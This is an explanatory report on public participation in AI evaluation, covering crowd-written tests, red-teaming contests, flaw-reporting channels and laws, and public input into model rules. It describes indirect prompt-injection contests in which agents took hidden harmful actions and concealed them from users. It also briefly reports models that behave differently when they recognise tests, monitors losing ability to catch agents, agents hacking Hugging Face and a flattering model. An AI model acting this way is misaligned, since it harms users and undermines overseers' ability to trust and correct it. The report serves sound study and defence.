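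A voting site collects whatever questions its visitors happen to ask, so a nurse who worries about one dangerous mistake in pregnancy advice needs a test that always checks for it. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, built a free website called Weval for such tests. CIP wants doctors, teachers and other people with practical experience to be able to test models themselves, as it explains in *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*.

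A test's author writes questions and a rubric that lists what a good answer should include or avoid. The site sends the questions to many models, and other AI models grade the answers against the rubric. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* describes how the site then combines tests into rankings.

For example, a midwife might ask what a pregnant woman should do about a severe headache and blurred vision. Her rubric could have four points: say that the symptoms may be serious, tell the woman to get urgent medical help, use plain language, and avoid recommending a medicine without knowing the woman's history. If all four counted equally, an answer that missed only the point about urgent help would score 75%, even though the woman could die without that help. The midwife would need to give that point much more weight, or make it a condition for passing.

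The AI graders are another weakness. CIP's own article, *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, finds that individual AI graders are prone to bias. Samiksha, a related project in India, relies more on people. CIP runs it with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays workers across India for small digital tasks. CIP's *Democracy and AI* reports that Samiksha includes more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and more than 100,000 evaluations done by hand.

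Local tests have found faults that a global ranking would probably miss. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP and Sri Lankan civil society groups tested models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included the local context. Twenty medical professionals reviewed the questions for a separate test on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages.

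People who disagree can also write a test together. CIP brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to decide what political bias in a chatbot would look like. They produced 400 questions and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and CIP reports more than 70% agreement across the political groups. In an OpenAI study, participants rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so the study couldn't show whether other people agreed with them.

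### Whether developers change their models

Developers respond to votes. Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to please voters, and Arena's researchers used 5 million votes to train an image generator that reached second place in Arena's image ranking. This made both models more popular with voters, but it is not evidence that they are safer.

There is much less evidence that tests written by the public influence developers. CIP says its evaluations influenced "model tuning, safety decisions, and release planning" in 2025, but it doesn't say which developer or model was involved or what changed. It does name Anthropic as a partner in tests of legal and agricultural advice in India, which makes it more likely that a developer will see those results. No developer has publicly credited a Weval test with a particular change to a model. CIP's website still lists Weval as a current project.

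A rising score on a Weval test is hard to interpret because the site is open and a developer can train a model on the published questions. A midwife who wrote questions for a test would have to keep some of them private to find out whether the model's advice had improved.

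## Public red-teaming events

At public red-teaming events, outsiders spend an hour, a day or several weeks trying to make AI models fail, and the organisers pass the results to the developers. Participants look for mistakes that nobody has thought to write down, whereas someone writing a test, such as a midwife checking pregnancy advice, must know in advance which mistake to look for. The AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised the first large event in 2023. The group's *Generative Red Team 3* explains that developers can't foresee every flaw in their own models.

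### How an event runs

**Recruitment.** Some events are open to anyone. At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, people queued for a seat, and in 2023 the organisers also flew in 220 students from 18 states. Other events are by invitation. Registration figures for online contests can overstate participation, because many people sign up and do nothing. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered for a ten-day contest and 217 took part.

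In each task, participants try to make a model fail in a specified way, such as making an arithmetic mistake or inventing a mountain range. Participants at DEF CON in 2023 had 50 minutes on a borrowed laptop, while online contests can last a month. Organisers usually hide the models' names so that reputations don't influence which models people attack.

A participant who thinks they have succeeded submits the conversation, and judges accept or reject it. The decision can be difficult. One DEF CON task was to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes how judges disagreed over whether a model had failed when a participant got it to rate doctors above other professions. When the task is to make an AI agent do something forbidden, software can check whether the agent did it.

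**Prizes and results.** In 2023 the top three participants each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500. By October 2026 developers were sponsoring a contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). After an event, the organisers give developers the data and may publish some of it.

### DEF CON 2023

The White House supported the first event, in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* counts 2,244 participants, who tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The 21 tasks covered subjects such as false information, bias and privacy. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes and judges accepted 2,702, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*.

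The organisers planned to release a report in February 2024 but released it in April, eight months after the event. ITPro Today noted that the report did not claim to settle how common such failures are. According to its summary, which appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), successful attempts often looked much like ordinary use. People who tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinions may accidentally steer it towards the answer they want to hear. Aggressive messages mostly got answers about as harmful as the messages themselves, and the models did not push people further.

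The organisers acknowledged that their data could not show whose model was safest, because they had not labelled the answers by company. Even with labels, the comparison would have been unfair, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete systems with extra layers of protection. The report calls itself a preliminary exploration. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

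### DEF CON 2024

Participants in the 2024 event had to document flaws instead of reporting single failures. All 495 tested the same system, the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo together with its safety filter. They received its model card, which sets out what the model is for and how well it performs. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by people who helped run and judge the event, defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. A participant therefore had to show that the model's behaviour systematically contradicted a claim in the card.

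One claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Even if it refuses exactly 95%, someone who asks 20 such questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.95^20), so one bad answer in 20 is no evidence against the claim. Twenty bad answers to 200 questions would be strong evidence, because a model that refuses 95% would give about ten on average, and would give 20 or more less than 1% of the time.

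Participants submitted 200 reports, and judging each one was like a small peer review. The judges sent most back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single failure of a known type. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then produced so many single failures of one common type that the judges stopped paying for that type after the first day. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single failures, and again when they stopped paying for that type. But he learned to collect proper evidence and earned $2,350 of the $7,400 paid out.

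Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single report. In his account for CSET, he describes submitting eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information. The judges told him he needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. His report showed that the model gave legal advice, got it wrong and described laws that did not exist.

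The judges struggled to apply the stricter standard to answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day they accepted only English, which excluded faults that appear in other languages. They also discovered that the organisers had connected the safety filter more permissively than expected, so some of the reported faults may have come from the event's set-up rather than the model.

### The contests for AI agents

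The largest events have since moved online and test AI agents. Most take place on a platform run by Gray Swan, an American security company. In spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that some of the models had not yet been released.

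A contest in late 2025 tested whether AI agents would obey harmful instructions hidden in the material they were reading, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

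Every model failed at least once, but the differences were large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of 37 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that more capable models were not uniformly safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a hard science test and the rate of successful attacks was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

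The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks against the other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude. Developers of weaker models can therefore learn much from faults in stronger ones.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. Participants could see the agent's whole previous conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, and the organisers asked companies to switch off additional filters. Both choices make the models look more vulnerable than they would be in use, but they applied to all 13 models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest.

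Newer models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In a November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tasks differed from those used in 2025, so these figures can't show whether models have improved since then.

### Singapore's regional challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wanted to know how AI models handle Asian cultures and languages. In November 2024 it brought together 54 specialists from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people took part online in December. The organisers asked them to behave like ordinary users and look for stereotypes in four models' answers.

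Before testing began, the specialists listed the prejudices that mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants added caste, which was missing from the American test that IMDA had started from. Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in Vietnam tends to work against the young. Trained reviewers from the region then judged the answers.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 accepted examples from the specialists and 1,887 from the online participants. Among the specialists' examples, 69.4% were in regional languages and 86.1% needed only one message. These are shares of accepted examples, not failure rates. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one message but only one point for succeeding with three, which gave them a reason to keep conversations short. They may also have been better at spotting prejudice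 in their own language than in English. IMDA treats the results as indicative.

A second challenge, in January 2026, gives better evidence on the effect of language because it used the same seven tasks in English and in regional languages. More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries had three hours to make AI applications reveal hidden information. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts their attempts into four groups. Success rates in regional languages were clearly higher than in English for two groups, with the widest gap at 53% to 22%, about the same for the third and lower for the fourth. An approach that worked in Vietnamese did not work in Malay, so a developer can't assume that testing in one Asian language covers another.

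### How much ground a crowd can cover

If a fault appears with probability *p* in each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tries is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The first DEF CON event produced about 165,000 messages, but the organisers counted the models' replies as messages too. People made only about half that many tries, divided among eight developers' models, which may not share the same faults. The event was therefore less likely to reveal a rare fault than 165,000 independent tries on one model, which would have an 81% chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 100,000 tries and a 15% chance of revealing one that appears once in a million.

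The tries were also not independent. The average conversation had nine messages, and someone pursuing one idea will often send several versions of the same request. The table shows how much the chances fall under stricter ways of counting.

| What counts as one independent try | Number of tries | Fault seen once in 100,000 tries | Fault seen once in a million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message, including replies | 165,000 | 81% | 15% |
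| Every message from a participant | about 82,000 | 56% | 8% |
| Every conversation | 17,469 | 16% | 2% |
| Every conversation with one developer's model, if divided equally | about 2,200 | 2% | 0.2% |

Participants concentrate on the same tasks and methods. At DEF CON, the most popular task attracted 2,350 conversations and the least popular 191. In the agent contest, people reused whatever had worked before, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers removed exact duplicates but not near-copies, and one group of 63 almost identical successes came from a single person.

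The formula can also underestimate the chance of finding a fault, because it assumes that testers try things at random. A good tester aims at likely weaknesses and may find in ten minutes a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a million messages. Public events are therefore better at finding faults that people look for than faults that nobody suspects, which can go unnoticed even when they appear.

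Larger events still test each model too little to find rare faults reliably. Gray Swan's 19 public contests since September 2024 have produced 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, or about 58,000 per model if divided equally. With that many conversations, testers would have only a 6% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million tries. They would need about 3 million independent tries on the same model to have a 95% chance. A chatbot with this fault that answers 100 million messages a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

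### Whether crowds find what experts and software miss

Developers say outsiders bring a variety of perspectives that their own staff can't. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that his company had a large evaluation team but still needed people with different backgrounds to "try things from different angles".

At DEF CON, Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, an important figure in Oklahoma's early history. The answer praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws. An engineer who had never heard of Murray would probably have seen nothing wrong. A German-speaking doctoral student at the event found that models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English.

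Local knowledge is less useful for breaking a model's security, where a few talented people find many of the successful attacks. Anyone can turn out to be one of them, and the best performer in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the 2025 agent contest, four of the five groups of similar attacks that worked most widely each came from a single person. An open contest is partly a search for talent, so the number of participants is a poor measure of how many different approaches they tried.

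Contributing is also getting harder for beginners. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, about 98% of active participants solved the introductory task and 34% solved the last one. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the most advanced models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. His company now offers beginners' tasks and certificates.

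The evidence is mixed on whether automated attacks work better than human ones. In 2025 Rob Mulla and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on a set of security puzzles. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only about 5% of participants used automation, and they may have been more skilled to begin with. The same year Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against attacks on language models. Automated methods beat most of them more than 90% of the time, while about 500 people in a contest between them got past every defence it included. Neither comparison gave people and software equal time and money.

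Software can repeat a question hundreds of times and measure how often the answer is bad, which few volunteers would want to do. It is less useful for deciding what to look for, as CSET (2024) points out. For example, a program built to detect invented laws would not detect what the answer about Murray left out. People also still need to judge cases where the harm is open to dispute.

Specialists can also compare models more fairly, because they can spend the same effort on each one. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Two withstood the tests, and testers broke each of the other two for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft has tried to combine expertise with local knowledge by working with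 universities and regional experts.

None of these events directly tested whether the public finds serious faults that specialists and automated systems miss. Such a test would give randomly chosen members of the public, specialists and an automated system the same model, tasks and budget, then count the serious faults that only one of the three found. The case for including the public relies on individual examples, and is strongest for faults that depend on language, place or profession.

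### Whether anything was fixed

After the 2023 event, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote that the organisers planned to give companies the data "so they can improve their LLMs". The summary of the organisers' later report does not mention any change to a model.

The 2024 event produced the clearest change. After Shea-Blymyer's report, the Allen Institute updated OLMo's model card to warn that the model might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes responsible users substantially less likely to submit invented court rulings, as some lawyers have done. They did not measure this effect, and the warning helps only people who read it. The model answered legal questions as before. The judges expected later versions of OLMo and its filter to benefit from the reports, but did not show that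 they had.

Results from Gray Swan's contests reach developers more regularly. After the 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave companies the attacks on their own models and gave the British and American government institutes the full data. It also turned the successful attacks into a test that researchers can use on new models. The contest has been repeated several times with new scenarios, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes it among the developer's safety tests. Developers are therefore using participants' contributions, at least to measure their models.

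Better scores do not prove that a contest made a model safer. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the collected attacks on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, probably too early for the contest to have affected its training. Later improvements will be just as hard to credit to participants unless developers publish what they changed. Tech Policy Press similarly criticized OpenAI's public challenge, asking for more openness about how the company acts on what testers find.

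Red teaming can be more effective while a system is still in development, according to research by two nonprofits, Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, summarised by the MacArthur Foundation. The spring 2025 contest included unreleased models, so their developers could correct faults before release. Gray Swan also runs private tests, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, for vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. Any resulting fixes may never become public.

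## Reporting flaws and incidents

Red-teaming events end after days or weeks, but people keep finding flaws for as long as they use a model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw may not have hurt anyone yet, whereas an incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Developers can prevent incidents by repairing flaws early, but the reporting laws in California and the European Union mainly cover serious incidents.

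### What happens to a good report

Suppose a school cook asks a chatbot to list the allergens in her recipes, and it leaves out sesame for a dish containing tahini. She knows that tahini is sesame paste, so she notices the mistake before anyone eats the dish, but a parent reading the same list might miss it.

One wrong answer could be a fluke, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. So the cook asks again in 20 new conversations, and sesame is missing from 14 of the answers. With so few tries, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. When she writes "sesame paste" instead of "tahini", all 20 answers are right. From this comparison, the developer can see that the model can list allergens but often fails to connect tahini with sesame.

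| Part of the report | The cook's entry | How the developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model name and version, used on the developer's own website | To find the right software |
| Time and place | 3 November 2026, Britain | To search its records and check local law |
| Steps | The exact question, asked in a new conversation | To reproduce the fault |
| Result | Sesame missing, although British food businesses must declare it | To confirm that this is a fault |
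| Frequency | 14 of 20 with "tahini", 0 of 20 with "sesame paste" | To find the cause and test a repair |
| Harm | None so far, but an allergic child could become seriously ill | To decide how urgent it is |
| Publicity | Not yet public; she plans to warn other cooks in a month | To plan the repair and any announcement |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model, since the same model may run on a website and inside many other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

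The cook must then find the right recipient, which even experienced AI researchers struggle to do. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. If the cook had used a catering company's app, she might have needed to tell both that company and the developer of the model the app uses.

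When the report arrives, the developer's staff triage it by checking whether they can reproduce the fault, whether someone has already reported it, how serious it is and which team should handle it. They could add a line about tahini to the system prompt the same day, but the model might still miss the sesame in halva or hummus, so staff should test a repair on foods the cook did not mention.

Publication usually comes last, after the developer has fixed the flaw or an agreed deadline has passed. Other cooks can then check their old menus, and other developers can test their own models for the same flaw.

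### Where people can send a report

| Channel | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report button in the product | A single bad answer | Little room for evidence such as repeated tests |
| Developer's form or email address | A documented fault in that developer's model | The developer decides whether anyone else hears of it |
| Bounty (a reward for reporting faults) | Security faults that take skill to find | Often excludes false or harmful answers |
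| Public incident database | Harm that has already become news | Its operator can't repair the model |
| Official channel | Security faults or very serious incidents | Narrow scope or a long form |

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, had 53. Only three accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, the public AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software companies handle security faults. OpenAI's form for reporting content, the one most relevant to ordinary users, offered neither anonymity nor a route to publication.

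Most bounties would probably reject a report that a chatbot said something false. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for outside reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Policies accepted reports of ordinary security failures in 91% of cases, but harmful output in 45% and hallucination (false statements presented as fact) in 17%. Companies have a practical reason to be selective. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something false, so a company that paid for every example would soon get more reports than it could handle.

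As a result, the flaws that get attention don't match well with the harm people experience. Most of the 320 incidents involving these companies that Piao and colleagues examined concerned the content of a system's output, whereas the companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The bounties are also more limited than their names suggest. According to Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic's bounty for faults in model safety was open only to people the company invited, and Google's covered three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google had defined.

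Public databases accept a wider range of problems, but they mostly collect news, and the cook's near miss would never have made the news. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an entry about the New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The case is serious, but it concerns how the police used the software and reveals little about how the software fails. Researchers can count such events by type and severity, but can't use them to describe the behaviour of a particular model.

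### California's reporting law

Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal where anyone can confidentially report a "critical safety incident", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers of the most powerful models must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

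The law sets a very high threshold for what counts as an incident. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it covers tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts too, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If a child had eaten the cook's dish and become ill, the chatbot's mistake would almost certainly not have counted.

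Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill by Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law. Wiener said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom's office published recommendations, not yet law, that include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois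 have adopted similar frameworks, so if California sets its reporting threshold too high, the problem could spread.

Someone who reports an incident through the portal may never learn the outcome. The emergency office must summarise incidents for the Governor and Legislature each year, starting in 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law on CounselStack.

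### The European Union's incident rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents to the authorities. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the rule's aims as early warning, accountability, quick correction and public trust. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance and a standard reporting template, expecting the rule to take effect in August 2026.

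In July 2026, however, the European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the news site Forkast. Article 73 concerns the same systems, so the delay probably postpones most of its practical effect too. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

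Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a national authority. But Forkast reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities needed to oversee the Act. In the other 18, people may have had no clear place to send a complaint.

### Proposals for a shared system

Software companies have developed coordinated disclosure over three decades. Under this practice, whoever finds a flaw agrees with the affected companies on when to fix it and when to make it public. Shayne Longpre and colleagues think flaw reporting for AI is decades behind. Longpre had already written about the problem with other researchers in 2025. Dai and colleagues describe that paper as a review of law, policy and existing disclosure methods, with a sample reporting workflow.

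*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends three measures that depend on one another. Standard report templates would give every developer the same information. Safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, would protect those who have to provoke a fault to document it. Coordination centres would pass reports to everyone affected. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

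FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built, puts the first and third measures into practice. It begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even when it is kept as evidence, so FLARE-AI directs people who answer yes to the third question to the proper authorities and doesn't let them continue. Everyone else can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are required. They can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

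OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting their own systems to it. That commitment does not include fixing the flaws people report. Security researchers warned that many near-identical reports could flood the system, and a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so by default FLARE-AI keeps no copies of reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

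### How often a report leads to a repair

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many reports developers act on. They can see only a handful of cases, which support different conclusions.

Piao and colleagues describe how researchers told several companies that hidden characters in a text could mislead their language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of the first complaints, which came from many people at once and were often funny enough to spread. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious flaws affect only a small group of users and would never go viral.

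Outside reports have improved the security of ordinary software, and disclosure has made repairs much faster. Flaws in a language model are harder for developers to fix because there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Users also often can't tell which version they are using, and a flaw may have disappeared by the time someone tries to reproduce it.

A developer could make its record easy to judge by publishing how many reports it received, how many it could reproduce, how many led to a fix and how long a fix typically took.

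### What patients' reports add in medicine

Drug regulators have long dealt with reports that prove little on their own, since a patient who gets a headache after taking a pill might have had one anyway. For decades most countries accepted reports of side effects only from health professionals, but since 2012 EU law has required member states to encourage patients to report directly.

Patients report drug reactions that professionals miss. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* cites a literature review in which about 11% to 35% of the reactions patients reported were missing from healthcare providers' voluntary reports. These figures measure the information patients add rather than the dangers they discover, because some of the reactions may have had nothing to do with the medicine.

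A British study compared 5,180 reports of suspected drug reactions from patients with 20,949 from professionals, all sent to the national Yellow Card scheme between October 2005 and September 2007. Patients typically listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail, according to *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance*. About the same proportion of reports were serious in each group, but the patterns of drugs and reactions differed. Combining the two groups' reports also revealed more possible links between drugs and reactions, according to *Comparison of Patient Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Systems in Nine Selected Countries*.

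Researchers look for signals by comparing one drug's reports with those for all other drugs. One common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

ratio = (reports of the reaction ÷ other reports, for this drug) ÷ (reports of the reaction ÷ other reports, for all other drugs)

A ratio well above 1 means that the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports. *Real world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system events* gives a ratio of 8.3 for breathing and chest problems with Spiriva Respimat, an inhaler. People use the inhaler because they have lung disease, and many of them would have had such problems without it. Consumers sent 85.5% of the reports about this drug, and their diagnoses may be less accurate than those of professionals, according to the study.

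The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose a public database holds 200 reports about one model, 40 of them about allergens, and 2,000 reports about other models, 100 of them about allergens. The ratio is (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (100 ÷ 1,900), or 4.75. The model may be worse at handling allergens, or more of its users may be cooks. The developer can find out by testing all the models on the same recipes, which is much quicker than a drug trial.

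Patient reporting produces useful signals because one authority collects reports about every company's drugs on a common form, has a baseline to compare them with, and can investigate and warn the public. For AI, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that combined individual reports in this way. They suggest that organisations using AI could start their own. A hospital, for example, could collect its staff's reports about software that writes up consultations. If several reports described mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and tell the supplier.

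Copying the medical reporting system would not be enough, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, while a pill stays the same for years. Unless each report records the chatbot's version, complaints about a fault that the developer has already repaired will make it hard to tell whether the repair worked.

### Real use and models that recognise tests

Reports from real use may become more valuable as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

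User reports can reveal faults that tests miss. In a hypothetical worst case, a model has a fault that appears in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when the model recognises a test. If it recognises 960 of 1,000 tests, only 40 can reveal the fault, and the developer has about a 33% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99^40). If the model recognised none of the tests, the developer would be almost certain to find it. After release, the fault would appear about 1,000 times in 100,000 conversations. If only one in 100 affected users reported it, the developer would receive about ten reports.

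Users can report only what they notice, though. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to report it, and someone who gives an AI agent a long task may see only the finished work. Developers therefore also use monitors, often other AI models, which check an agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop it before it does harm. But tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The research behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

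A person may notice damage that a monitor missed, such as a deleted file or a payment nobody authorised. A useful report about an AI agent would include the original request and a record of the agent's actions, because the mistake may have happened hours before anyone saw its effect. Most users can't provide that record unless the developer keeps it and lets them attach it.

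## Public input into the rules for model behaviour

A flaw report can show that a model broke a rule, but not whether the rule was good. If a chatbot refuses to write a speech for a politician, one user will call it a fault and another sensible caution. Developers settle such questions in their behaviour rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people to help with theirs. Meta and the Belgian government have instead brought people together to learn about the issues and debate them before giving their views.

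### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to write a constitution for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how they used the answers to train a language model. They believe it was the first to be trained on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently both talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. The researchers added this filter because trial runs without it had attracted many useless submissions. The filter left out many people who know little about AI but may still have to live with its effects. The researchers expected it to introduce little bias because 58% of Americans already knew of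 ChatGPT, but fewer people will have met both conditions.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements. It had earlier helped to shape Taiwan's rules on ride-sharing. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

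The researchers had started the vote with 21 examples of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, to show people what a useful statement looked like. They thought these examples were unlikely to have made a material difference. However, the public voted nine of the 21 into the final text, either alone or merged with similar statements, and about one in eight of its 75 principles draw on them.

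### How Polis finds agreement across groups

A simple count of votes would let a large group outvote a small one on every statement. Polis therefore sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and gives the highest scores to statements that all the groups support. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member will agree:

estimated agreement = (1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number of votes)

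It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from producing extreme results. A statement with no votes in a group starts at one half, and a single vote in favour raises the estimate to two thirds, not 100%.

Suppose that 100 people in one group and 50 in another vote on two statements.

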